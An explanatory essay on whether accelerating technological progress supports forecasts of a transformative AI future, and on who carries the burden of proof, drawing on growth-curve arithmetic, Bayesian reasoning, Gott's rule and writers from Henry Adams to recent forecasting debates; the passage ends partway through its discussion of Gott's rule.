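# Accelerating technological progress as evidence of a transformative future, and who bears the burden of proof

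## The argument from acceleration

Accelerating change is the observation that technology has developed faster and faster over recent history, and the expectation that it will change human life more deeply and sooner than past experience suggests. The idea is more than a century old. Its supporters have cited coal output, computer chips and, lately, AI systems. Many of them conclude that a "technological singularity" lies ahead, after which the world would be too different from ours for anyone today to foresee. Economists, philosophers and some of the people who collect the data dispute this.

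Stripped down, the argument has three premises:

1. Technology has been speeding up.
2. The speed-up will continue.
3. If the speed-up continues, the world will be transformed.

The conclusion is that the world will be transformed, meaning changed at least as much as the industrial revolution changed it. Supporters often add that anyone who denies this must show that progress is slowing. That is a claim about the burden of proof (the obligation to supply evidence, without which the other side's view stands) rather than a fourth premise, and it could be mistaken even if all three premises were true.

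The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1, that technology has sped up, matters because it is the main evidence for premise 2, that technology will keep speeding up. This inference is inductive, so it can fail even if every record of the past is accurate.

### Four shapes of growth

Testing whether technology is "speeding up" first requires defining what would count. A growing quantity can follow one of four basic curves. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so the growth rate (the proportional change per period) and the doubling time stay constant. In superexponential growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, and in the hyperbolic form the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. A sigmoid, or S-curve, starts out nearly exponential, passes an inflection point and levels off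 at a ceiling.

If *x* is the quantity, *r* and *c* are constants and *K* is the ceiling, the amount added per unit of time is *c* for linear growth, *rx* for exponential, *rx*² for hyperbolic and *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*) for the standard sigmoid. All the curves in this table start at 100 and grow by 20% in the first period.

| Period | Linear | Exponential | Superexponential (hyperbolic) | Sigmoid (ceiling 400) |
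|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 140 | 144 | 150 | 142 |
| 3 | 160 | 173 | 200 | 166 |
| 4 | 180 | 207 | 300 | 191 |
| 5 | 200 | 249 | 600 | 216 |
| 10 | 300 | 619 | infinite at period 6 | 322 |
| 20 | 500 | 3,834 | – | 392 |

After two periods all four columns lie between 140 and 150, and an observer with slightly noisy measurements could not tell them apart. By period 20 the sigmoid has nearly stopped at 392, while the exponential curve has reached 3,834. The hyperbolic curve first doubles in three periods, then in one and a half, then in three quarters of a period, and it reaches infinity at period 6. No real quantity can do that, so anyone who fits a hyperbola to data has to expect the fit to fail before then. How high the quantity gets before the fit fails is an open question.

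### Two meanings of "accelerating"

A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year gains 3 in the first year. After about 23 years it has doubled and gains 6 a year. After a century it stands at about 1,922 and gains nearly 58 a year. It is accelerating in the sense that its absolute gains rise every year, but its growth rate and doubling time stay constant. In a stricter sense, acceleration means that the growth rate itself rises. This sense is more useful, and "acceleration" has this meaning here unless qualified.

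The two senses can conflict. A quantity that stands at 100 and grows at 3% a year gains 3 a year; if it later stands at 200 and grows at 2%, it gains 4. That series can truthfully be called either accelerating or slowing. The same is true of the sigmoid in the table, whose gains rise from 20 in the first period to 25 in the fifth while its growth rate drops from 20% to 13%, even though it had a ceiling from the beginning. So if premise 1 means only that the gains keep getting bigger, it is easy to establish but consistent with three of the four curves.

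### The argument since 1904

The American historian Henry Adams confused the two meanings in one of the earliest numerical versions of the argument, the chapter *A Law of Acceleration* (1904). The world's coal output, counted as usable power, had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and Adams called this a rate of acceleration. A ten-year doubling time is a constant growth rate of about 7% a year. To show acceleration in the strict sense, he needed a longer doubling time before 1800, which he guessed was fifty years, or perhaps twenty-five, since "the period matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". For support, he started with an ocean steamer's 30,000 horsepower in 1905 and halved it every ten years back to 234 in 1835, but he gave no measured figure for 1835 to compare with the calculated one. From this he concluded that every American alive in 2000 would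 know how to control unlimited power. He also complained that scientists fifty years earlier had simply assumed that the pace could not last, which is close to the modern demand that doubters produce their evidence.

Five years later Adams built a true acceleration into the rule. His essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, collected in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, divides the history of thought into phases, each lasting the square root of the one before. He put the mechanical phase at 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The electric phase would then last about seventeen and a half years and the "ethereal" phase about four, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran a century longer, the limit moved to about 2025. Both dates have passed. Adams chose the calculation's only input, the length of the mechanical phase, and the square-root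 rule guaranteed an early end whatever length he chose. He also allowed that there might instead be an indefinitely long stationary period of the kind the economist John Stuart Mill had expected.

The architect Daniel Burnham made the same inference without the arithmetic at a town planning conference in London in 1910. He argued that development had sped up so much in fifty years that his listeners' sons and grandsons would demand and get results that would stagger the people in the room. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good added a mechanism. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design better machines still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

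In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge combined Good's mechanism with the observation that computer hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades. Largely on that basis, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and he wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. (The inventor Ray Kurzweil later widened the chip trend into a general "law of accelerating returns".) Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong, which too few writers in this literature do. Hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed to keep them going. On his account, a slowdown would count heavily against the forecast, but doubters may have other grounds too.

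### What a transformed future would be

These writers had different futures in mind. Burnham expected staggering improvement within two generations. Adams expected society to need a new kind of mind. Vinge predicted a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, with the human era ending soon after. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), Kurzweil predicts that human and artificial intelligence will fuse in the mid-2040s. Many economists who study AI use less dramatic measures, such as productivity, wages and inequality.

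How strong premise 3 needs to be depends on which of these standards is used. Steady growth of 3% a year for a century multiplies a quantity by about nineteen, and someone with a low standard might call that a transformation even though the growth rate never rose. No amount of ordinary technology could meet Vinge's standard, because he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he foresaw only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The industrial-revolution standard falls between these two, and whether a continued trend would meet it is an open question.

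None of these definitions requires that the transformed world be a better one. In *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, Verdoux (2009) uses acceleration to argue that danger is growing. Verdoux holds that the gravest dangers to humanity come from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and that because these technologies are developing exponentially, the dangers are growing exponentially too. As evidence, Verdoux counts 23 categories of existential risk (risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential), compared with one or two before 1945. The number of categories on a philosopher's list is a weak measure of danger, and the deduction holds only if risk grows in step with technology and defences do not keep up. Even so, a curve used to support premises 1 and 2 does not show whether people will like the result.

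### Where a sceptic can resist

A sceptic can reject premise 1 by holding that technology has advanced at a steady 3% a year for a century and will do so for another. This view denies that the growth rate has been rising, without claiming a slowdown at any date, past or future. The objection works only if the premise is about growth rates. If it is about absolute gains, the sceptic should grant it and ask whether ordinary exponential growth is enough to transform anything. A sceptic can also question the measure of progress. Adams used coal output, and he needed a further argument to show that it represented technology as a whole, let alone thought.

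Rejecting premise 2, by contrast, does involve a claim about slowing, namely that the curve will at some future date fall below its extrapolated path. The slowing may be mild, since a growth rate that stops rising and stays constant is enough to leave a superexponential path. It also need not have begun. In period 2 of the table, the sigmoid is at 142 and the exponential at 144, so a sceptic who correctly believed in the ceiling would find almost no evidence of it in the data.

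The long quarrel between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, is over this premise. Modis argues that whatever grows under competition runs into natural limits, so that what looks like an exponential is the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil has answered that the two of them merely disagree about how long the curves will take to level off. If that is right, a measurement of today's pace cannot settle it. Sceptics have their own trouble here, since a ceiling is hard to locate from below. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72%; Fisher and Severini put American internet use at around 92% and still rising. (Modis had presented the figure as notional.)

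The remaining option is to accept premises 1 and 2 and reject premise 3. On this view, technology keeps accelerating, but the world still does not change on the scale of the industrial revolution. One reason might be that we can know how fast computers are improving without knowing how much further they have to go. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, some participants put the largest computers within three orders of magnitude (about ten doublings) of the human brain, while others suspected a shortfall of as much as ten orders (about 33 doublings). The philosopher John Searle would add that no number of doublings produces a mind, because in his view intelligence belongs to biology. Another reason might be bottlenecks. The economists Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson argue that slow innovation in one sector holds back every sector that depends on it. Slow progress elsewhere could then limit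 economic growth even if chips kept improving at the expected rate.

So the demand to show that progress is slowing is too narrow. Evidence of a slowdown would help someone who rejects premise 1 and lend some support to a sceptic about premise 2, but its absence refutes neither of them and has little bearing on premise 3. The demand does reflect a sound complaint, because someone who concedes a long rising record and then says it will stop, without giving a reason, has offered very little. It would be fairer to ask sceptics which premise they reject and why. How much more they need to show is a separate question, which the essayists Holden Karnofsky, Stefan Schubert and Scott Alexander have each written about.

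### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, would return the burden of proof to those who ask skeptics to demonstrate a slowdown. Their January 2025 preprint interprets existing literature and presents no new data. It divides participants in the debate into "transformationalists", who hold that continued AI development will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", a looser group who doubt it. Each camp has a strong and a weak wing. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, treat the change as inevitable. Their example of a weak transformationalist is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks the change likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves technically feasible. These conditions correspond roughly to premise 2 and part of premise 3. Weak skeptics, such as Modis, also make long-run forecasts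 but prefer other curves. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think such forecasts cannot be made meaningfully or are not worth making. They do not predict a slowdown, so they have no reason to accept an obligation to demonstrate one.

Fisher and Severini argue that the camps differ less in their knowledge of the machines than in their picture of technological history. They reduce the disagreement to three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and which trajectory innovation will take. They describe three possible trajectories. Innovation stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster than new ideas can remove them, holds steady if the two keep pace, and heads for a singularity if ideas outpace bottlenecks and each idea makes the next easier. Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists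 carry a "high argumentative burden" because they need favourable answers to all three questions. Fisher and Severini add that belief in the outcome can help bring it about, since states and companies that think AGI (artificial general intelligence, which matches or exceeds people across many tasks) is coming will race to build it first.

The classification is useful, but Fisher and Severini claim too much when they treat the answers as beyond scientific proof. Economists can measure whether new ideas are getting harder to find, and the study itself cites such measurements. Fisher and Severini also blur the two meanings of acceleration. They contrast "exponential" growth with a "steady state" in which innovation continues at a roughly proportional rate, but growth at a constant proportional rate is exponential, and the world they call a singularity requires a rising growth rate.

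The point about the burden of proof applies most strongly to people who call the transformation inevitable, because they have to be sure of every premise. Giving it a one-in-five chance requires far less. If each of three premises had a probability of 60% given the ones before it, the conclusion would already have a probability of about 22%.

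## Who has to prove what

"Burden of proof" has at least four meanings, which can put the burden on different people. Someone who demands that sceptics prove a slowdown could mean any of them. In law, the burden of proof decides which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In debate, it means that whoever asserts something must support it. Some people use it to mean a presumption in favour of the status quo. For people who reason in probabilities, it is the gap between how likely a claim looked beforehand and how likely its supporters now say it is.

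### Courts, debates and the status quo

*Burden of Proof* (Walton, 1988) defines the burden as the strength of argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. Courts fix that strength in advance. An ordinary civil claim needs a preponderance of the evidence, a few kinds need "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Criminal courts demand so much because convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than freeing a guilty one. Which side bears the burden is a matter of policy and varies between jurisdictions. In England, a defendant who blames an accident partly on the victim has to prove the victim was careless, while in some American states victims have to prove they were careful.

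Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, show something similar outside courtrooms with an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. An owner wants an investor to put money into his property, and a third person opposes it. The investor will do so only if he becomes convinced that the property is profitable, so if nobody says anything, the owner loses. Wigmore called this the "risk of nonpersuasion". Who bears it depends on what the listener will do if left in doubt. Believers bear the risk when addressing a minister who will ignore AI until persuaded otherwise, while sceptics bear it when addressing a fund manager who has already bet on an AI boom, even if both listeners have read the same studies.

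The debater's rule, "He who asserts must prove", is easier to apply, provided we know what each side has asserted. Walton and Macagno distinguish a dispute, in which each side defends its own thesis, from a dissent, in which one side has a thesis and the other only casts doubt on it. Someone who says that AI progress will stall by 2030 has entered a dispute and must give reasons, while someone who says "you haven't shown that it will continue" is dissenting and only has to find weaknesses in the case for continued progress. But showing that this case is weak doesn't show that the world will stay much as it is, and it gives the dissenter no special right to plan as if it will.

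Walton describes a stricter version of the rule from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. Under it, whoever opens the discussion by asserting a proposition carries the burden of proof throughout, and everyone should presume the proposition false until that person has met the burden. This may be a good way to run a discussion, but it is a bad way to forecast, because the presumption depends on who speaks first. The claim that growth will speed up would be presumed false if an enthusiast opened by asserting it, but true if a sceptic opened by denying it.

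A presumption in favour of the status quo avoids this problem but creates another, because the status quo can be defined in several ways when a quantity is growing. "Things will stay as they are" could mean that technology stays at today's level, that it keeps improving at today's rate, or that the rate keeps rising as it has lately. Hardly anyone holds the first view. Sceptics who expect steady growth hold the second and believers in a transformative future hold the third, and each side can say that the other is predicting a change.

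Even when one side has the burden of proof, its failure to meet that burden is only limited evidence against its claim. In a case Walton discusses, a customer without a receipt claims that a dry cleaner lost her dress. The cleaner's books show no dress, and the judge rules for the cleaner. Had the customer argued instead that she must have delivered the dress because the cleaner couldn't prove she had *not*, she would have committed the fallacy of arguing from ignorance. "Nobody has shown that progress is slowing, so it will continue" has the same form. The argument becomes reasonable if people have looked hard for a slowdown with methods that would have found one. Similarly, Walton says that if a thorough FBI investigation of a suspected spy turns up nothing, that is some reason to think him innocent. But if progress is in the early part of an S-curve, even a thorough search can miss the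 distant ceiling.

### The burden as a gap between probabilities

Hahn and Oaksford have objected to applying the legal notion of burden of proof to ordinary argument, calling this a "hasty transference". A court needs a threshold because it has to reach a verdict, but two people arguing about the next fifty years usually don't need one, since each can just become more or less confident. Walton and Macagno, who report the objection, reply that everyday arguments share the structure of a trial, with a thesis to prove and a standard of proof to meet. For forecasts, Hahn and Oaksford seem closer to the truth, at least until somebody has to act, because there is no judge and believers and sceptics have rarely agreed on a thesis, let alone a standard.

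Probabilities make the burden measurable. A *prior* is the probability that someone gives a claim before considering the evidence in question. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects them:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the prior probability of a transformative future is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that we would have a 90% chance of seeing today's acceleration if such a future were coming, and a 30% chance if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so the odds become 3 to 9. The probability more than doubles, to 25%, but the transformation is still unlikely.

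The 30% is the weak point, because it is right only if a world without a transformation would usually show no acceleration. Suppose instead that, without a transformation, technology would speed up for another decade or two and then level off. Today's acceleration would then be almost as likely as it is with a transformation, say 80%. The likelihood ratio would be 90/80, or 1.125, and the probability of a transformation would rise from 10% to only about 11%. Better data on the acceleration would hardly help, because it occurs in both futures.

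In practice, transformation has more than one alternative, and the evidence also shifts probability among them. The next table uses invented numbers and splits the 90% probability not assigned to transformation evenly between two kinds of sceptic.

| What is coming | Probability before | Chance of seeing today's acceleration | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | 10% | 90% | 18% |
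| Speed-up, then a plateau | 45% | 80% | 73% |
| Steady growth throughout | 45% | 10% | 9% |

Believers are right that acceleration is strong evidence against the sceptical view that growth will be steady, whose probability falls from 45% to 9%. But most of that lost probability goes to another sceptical view, that growth will plateau. To tell a plateau from a transformation, we need evidence on which the two views make different predictions, such as whether the inputs that drive the trend are running out.

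On this account, the size of the burden depends on how far someone wants to shift the probability of a transformation. Raising it from 10% to 50% takes evidence that is nine times likelier if a transformation is coming than if it isn't, and raising it from 10% to 90% takes evidence that is 81 times likelier. Confident sceptics also carry a burden, which slogans about extraordinary claims tend to leave out. Lowering the probability from 10% to 1% takes evidence that is eleven times likelier if no transformation is coming.

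People can also argue well and still be wrong about the future. Walton describes a Canadian television programme, *The Great Debate*, whose audience voted before and after hearing the speakers. The side that gained the most votes won, even if most of the audience still disagreed with it. A likelihood ratio measures something like that gain. Believers in a transformative future could win such a debate with the acceleration evidence even if their conclusion is probably false.

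### Three arguments for asking more of sceptics

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (August 2021), Karnofsky defended a forecast that AI will be able to automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress, with a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He thought it reasonable to react that such forecasts are "too wild" to believe, and had shared that reaction. He proposed that it usually rests on some simple way of looking at the matter that makes the claim improbable. For example, a founder who says her start-up will be the next Google may have no obvious flaw in her plan, but most start-ups don't become Google. That gives a prior, and we can then ask what is different about hers.

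The lowest prior Karnofsky considers is for his own suggestion that this may be the most important century in history. If humanity's past and future together contain between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, a century picked at random has a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and if civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance falls below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky answers that ours isn't a random century. If people go on to build a galaxy-wide civilisation, they will probably launch it fairly early in that long future, and we live early. This raises the prior to about 1 in 1,000. He claims 15–30%, so even from there the remaining evidence has to multiply the odds by roughly 180 to 430. He acknowledges a gap of about a hundredfold and points to other ways in which the present is unusual, including how recently people built the first computer.

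A second, much milder prior comes from a report by Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky then co-ran. Using little more than how long and how hard people have been trying to build AI, the report gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky considers his own figures "not much" higher and concludes that he faces no enormous burden. He is right about 2036, since evidence with a ratio of about 1.3 would close the gap. For the later dates he does face a burden, though one that good evidence could meet. He needs a ratio of nearly 7 for 2060 and evidence with a ratio of 8 for 2100, more than twice as strong as the evidence in the worked example.

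Karnofsky's main contribution is to show that judging a forecast "too wild" is the first step in a calculation. Which prior to start from is still open. The century argument and the Open Philanthropy report answer different questions, and people who feel that the forecasts are wild will find the century argument more relevant. Karnofsky also objects to any rule of reasoning that would reliably lead people who did live in the most important century to deny it. This is a good objection to a rule that no evidence could overturn, but a weaker one to a rule that starts with a low probability, because a rule that is wrong in one century out of a thousand is usually right.

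By May 2026 the argument had become more aggressive. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, addresses people who distrust speculation and want clear empirical trends. Until recently, he says, that caution may have favoured long timelines, because forecasts rested on theory. A well-known forecast from 2020 compared the computing power used to train AI with that of the human brain, and its dates varied by decades depending on which biological process was used for the comparison. Now there are trends in the length of tasks AI models can complete, which the testing organisation METR measures, and in customers' growing spending on AI. Schubert argues that very long timelines would require this revenue growth to slow dramatically, and that "those who claim that have the burden of proof". He accepts that the trend could break, but denies that predicting a break is the conservative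 position.

Schubert is right when a sceptic predicts an early stall without giving a reason. But revenue growth this fast has to slow dramatically in every future, including the ones he expects. JoshYou, a commenter who takes Schubert's side, says it would be "stupid" to project the AI company Anthropic's growth in early 2026 over the rest of the year, and expects a slowdown within a few months. So nearly everyone predicts a slowdown, and they disagree about how high revenue will be when it comes. Even if AI revenue became a large share of the economy, the economy wouldn't necessarily grow much faster. JoshYou thinks the revenue strongly suggests that transformative AI is close, but doesn't prove it.

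The same month, Scott Alexander made a more careful demand in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He grants that all exponentials eventually level off, but complains that people use this to suggest that AI will level off just before it becomes alarming. He thinks anyone who claims that the trend will *never* reach some alarming level should do one of two things. They can model what drives the trend, with figures for things like data-centre construction and algorithmic progress, and say where existing models go wrong. Or they can treat AI as a black box and explain why they don't apply Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has.

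This is fair to the person it addresses, because "never" is a strong claim that needs support under any of the four meanings. It doesn't apply to a dissenter who says only that the trend might stop too soon. A believer who is sure that the trend *will* reach the alarming level should also have to choose between a model and a default. Alexander would presumably accept this, since he says that understanding the process is the best way to predict how long a trend will last.

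### Three arguments for asking more of believers

Ted Sanders argues the opposite in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He is writing about existential risk from AI rather than growth, but the same reasoning applies. Nobody has built AGI or superintelligence. No technology has been deadly enough to kill everyone, and no highly deadly one has been cheap and easy to copy. No supply chain has been automated completely enough to sustain itself. Sanders suggests that a sceptic can simply point to this record, whereas those who are worried claim "an imminent departure from historical precedent" and need a model that explains why the future will differ from the past. He hypothesizes that the worried camp relies so much on long theoretical arguments because it has no precedents to cite.

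A list of things that have never happened is weaker evidence than it looks, because every invention was unprecedented until someone made it. The relevant evidence is how many serious attempts have failed. People have been trying to build AGI for about seven decades, with far more effort in the later years, and Karnofsky is right that we can infer little from this about the next few decades. Hardly anyone has tried to build self-sustaining supply chains, so we can infer even less from their absence. Precedent does put a burden of proof on people who expect a departure from it soon, but the size of that burden depends on the prior, and Sanders doesn't rely on precedent alone when he forecasts. He and his co-author gave only a 0.4% chance that AI would do nearly all human work at human cost or less by 2043, but 41% by 2100, and in defending those numbers he wrote that merely extrapolating base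 rates "would be a big blunder".

Yarrow Bouchard, replying beneath Schubert's essay, rejects trends as evidence unless they come with an explanation. If we extended the curve of an accelerating car far enough, the car would exceed the speed of light, but we don't extend it because we know how cars work. Many companies and industries have had a few years of growth that, if continued, would have given them the whole world economy. Bouchard quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who said in a talk that if people predict that a statistical trend will continue but give no "hard-to-vary" account of its cause, "you're being told a wizard did it". An account is hard to vary if every detail is needed for the explanation, so that nobody can adjust it to fit whatever happens. Bouchard argues that AI revenue has no such account. It could be a step towards AGI, but an investment bubble or a set of profitable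 narrow tools would produce it too.

The last point is the best one, and it is the plateau problem again. If useful but limited AI predicts rising revenue about as well as coming AGI does, the likelihood ratio is near 1 and rising revenue is little evidence that AGI is coming. An unexplained trend can still be useful, since people predicted the tides and the seasons from regularities long before they could explain them. Bouchard also compares AI revenue with share prices, which nobody can forecast by extending last year's chart. But patterns in share prices disappear because traders who spot them act on them, and this doesn't happen to trends in engineering. The AI trend also has a partial explanation, since companies are buying more computing power and researchers are finding better algorithms, though we have no account of when those causes will run out.

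Deutsch's standard also applies to Bouchard's side. Someone who expects AI revenue to level off is predicting a change and needs to explain what will cause it. If they instead expect the economy to keep growing at its usual pace, they are extending a trend and need to explain why it will last. Bouchard notes that most economists and professional investors don't expect AGI within a decade. That may well be a reason to doubt that AGI will arrive that soon, but it is an appeal to authority and doesn't provide the explanation Deutsch asked for.

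The most academic version of the argument is in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), where the philosopher David Thorstad argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He defines an extraordinary claim in a footnote as one with a low prior probability, which makes his position Bayesian and clearer than most uses of the slogan. He is arguing against the intelligence explosion that Good predicted, continued until machines surpass people by about as much as people surpass mice. For Thorstad, it is not enough to show that this is physically possible or that the evidence doesn't rule it out. Its defenders have to show that very fast growth will be *sustained* across many orders of magnitude. Current growth rates can't establish that growth will be sustained, because fast growth often slows. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but in 2019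 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad's conclusion depends on the prior, but he gives no figure for it. If the prior is 1 in 10, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 makes the hypothesis as likely as not. If it is 1 in 1,000, the ratio has to be 999. Karnofsky would also dispute that accelerating growth is so unusual, since he sees economic history as a whole, as opposed to the last two centuries, as mostly a story of acceleration. Thorstad is also arguing only against forecasts of godlike machines. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and he considers ordinary exponential growth often too slow to produce godlike machines, since a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year. A forecast that AI will change the world as much as the industrial revolution did could be right even if all his arguments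 are sound. That forecast needs its own prior, and there is no reason to give it the same one as the forecast of godlike machines.

### Two trends that cannot both continue

Both camps claim continuity for themselves. Schubert has the growth of AI, and Sanders has the historical record. Karnofsky states the economic version of the record fairly before answering it: the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for more than two hundred years, and the AI he describes could imply growth of 100% a year or more. If so, the following three statements can't all stay true for long:

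1. AI capability keeps doubling at something like its recent pace.
2. AI that capable would push economic growth far above a few percent a year.
3. The economy keeps growing at a few percent a year.

Schubert keeps the first claim and gives up the third, while Bouchard doubts the first. The second also has opponents. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that Schubert cites, economists expected growth of just 3.5% a year by 2050, even when asked to assume that AI would outperform the best humans in research, coding and leadership by 2030. They seem to think AI could become that capable without the economy growing much faster. Schubert suspects that they hadn't really taken in the assumption, which may be true, but their position is coherent.

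Assuming that trends continue therefore doesn't settle who carries the burden of proof, because everyone involved either expects a familiar trend to break or denies a connection that many people find obvious. Comparing how long the trends have lasted doesn't settle it either. Under Lindy's law, we would expect growth of a few percent to last another two centuries and an AI boom that began around 2019 to last about seven more years, which seems to favour the sceptics. But someone who applied the same rule in 1750 would have expected the slow growth of earlier centuries to continue for a very long time, just before the industrial revolution ended it.

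The conflict also takes time to appear. Capability can double many times while AI is still a small part of the economy, so a few more years of rapid progress and ordinary growth would fit nearly everybody's view. If AI matched skilled people at most work for a decade or two and growth still didn't change, that would be strong evidence against the second statement. Until something like that happens, the useful arguments are about the link between capability and growth, and they depend more on economics than on rules of debate.

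### What a mistake would cost

Criminal law sets its standard of proof according to how bad a mistake would be, and some people want forecasters to do the same. Karnofsky concedes that no field of experts studies his claims, but says that, "given the stakes", we shouldn't ignore the claims for that reason. Walton gives two examples of this kind of reasoning. A doctor in an emergency who is unsure whether a patient is in danger should presume that they are, provided that the downsides of acting are acceptable. A man who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded should handle it as if it were.

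The stakes change how probable something has to be before we act on it, but they don't change the probability itself, just as treating a gun as loaded doesn't make it more likely to be loaded. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than *C*/*L*. If the loss is twenty times the cost, the threshold is 5%, and the two people in the worked example, at 11% and 25%, should both take the precaution without having to settle their disagreement first. If the loss is only five times the cost, the threshold is 20%, and their disagreement matters because only the person at 25% should take the precaution.

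Mistakes in either direction can also cause harm. Thorstad says that the singularity hypothesis has helped to move philanthropic money away from causes such as global health and towards preventing AI catastrophe. If the hypothesis is false, sick people have lost help they could have had. If a transformation is coming and nobody has prepared, the harm may be far greater. But high stakes alone can't justify a lower burden of proof. Karnofsky notes that people throughout history have claimed enormous importance for their own causes, and that most of them must have been wrong. A rule that lowered the burden for whoever described the biggest stakes would favour all of these people, especially those who made the most extravagant claims.

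The burden of proof depends on the decision. Funding some research into AI safety is cheap and easy to reverse, so a modest probability of transformation is enough to justify it. Stopping the development of a useful technology, or giving up saving for retirement because the world will soon be unrecognisable, requires a much higher probability. Someone who puts the chance of a transformation at 10% can fund the research and keep saving for retirement without being inconsistent.

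## What to expect of a trend when nothing else is known

Scott Alexander would use Lindy's law to forecast that the AI trend will last about as long again as it already has. The law is one of a few rules that forecast from very little information, such as how long something has lasted or how often people have tried and failed. People who expect the AI boom to continue reason this way when they cite the years it has already lasted, as do people who doubt that AGI is near when they cite the decades in which nobody has built it.

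### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott worked out a precise version of Lindy's law. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and reasoned that there was nothing special about the timing of his visit. He therefore had a 50% chance of being there during the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that half, the Wall would have three times its current age left, and at the end it would have a third of its current age left. So he told a friend that the Wall had an even chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. Gott (1993) published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, where he estimated with 95% confidence that our species would have a total lifespan of 0.2 to 8 million years.

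The general formula follows from the same idea. Suppose you come across a trend at a random moment and it has lasted *T* years so far. The share of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend will end within *t* more years only if that share is greater than *T*/(*T* + *t*), so

chance of ending within *t* more years = *t*/(*t* + *T*)

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander counts AI scaling from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is then 2/9, or 22%. The chance that it ends within seven more years is 50%, so the median forecast is seven more years. Alexander says we should expect this "on average", but the mean is infinite. If we count only the next 70 years, the mean is about 17 years. If we count the next 700, it is about 32, and each further tenfold extension adds about 16.

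Other writers define Lindy's law more loosely. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien civilisations might last, uses it to mean that remaining life expectancy is proportional to age. Lifetimes then follow a power law, in which the probability of a lifetime *L* is proportional to 1/*L* raised to some exponent. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) notes that the mean lifetime is infinite when the exponent is 2 or less. The exponent in Gott's rule is 2.

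### When did the trend begin?

The formula's only input is the age of the trend, and people can reasonably disagree about it. Alexander admits that the choice of 2019 is somewhat arbitrary and that AI has been improving dramatically since at least GPT-1, an early language model he dates to 2017. Others might start in 2024 if they think today's methods are newer, or in the 1950s if they have the whole field in mind.

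| Trend counted from | Approximate age in years | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it lasts at least 24 more years, to 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 50% | 8% |
| 2019 | 7 | 22% | 23% |
| 2017 | 9 | 18% | 27% |
| 1950s | 70 | 3% | 74% |

The choice of date therefore matters more than most of the evidence people argue about. It also complicates the argument from acceleration. If AI sped up in 2024, the current pace is only about two years old, and Gott's rule predicts that it will end sooner than a pace that had held since 2019. That end could be another speed-up rather than a slowdown, because Alexander applies the rule to the time until a trend "changes shape".

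The result also depends on how we define a random moment. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, suggests counting people instead of years. If the number of people wondering when AGI will arrive grows exponentially, half of everyone who ever wonders will do so during the last doubling before it arrives. If that number doubles every two years, a random member of the group should give AGI an even chance of arriving within two years, no matter how old the field is.

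### What Gott's rule leaves out

Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, tested the rule on cases where we know the answer. You meet a woman at her 50th birthday party, and the rule gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. In another case, you wake up in a locked room where a timer releases poison gas after 30 minutes, and it has been running for 20. You have ten minutes to live, but the rule gives you a two-in-three chance of having longer.

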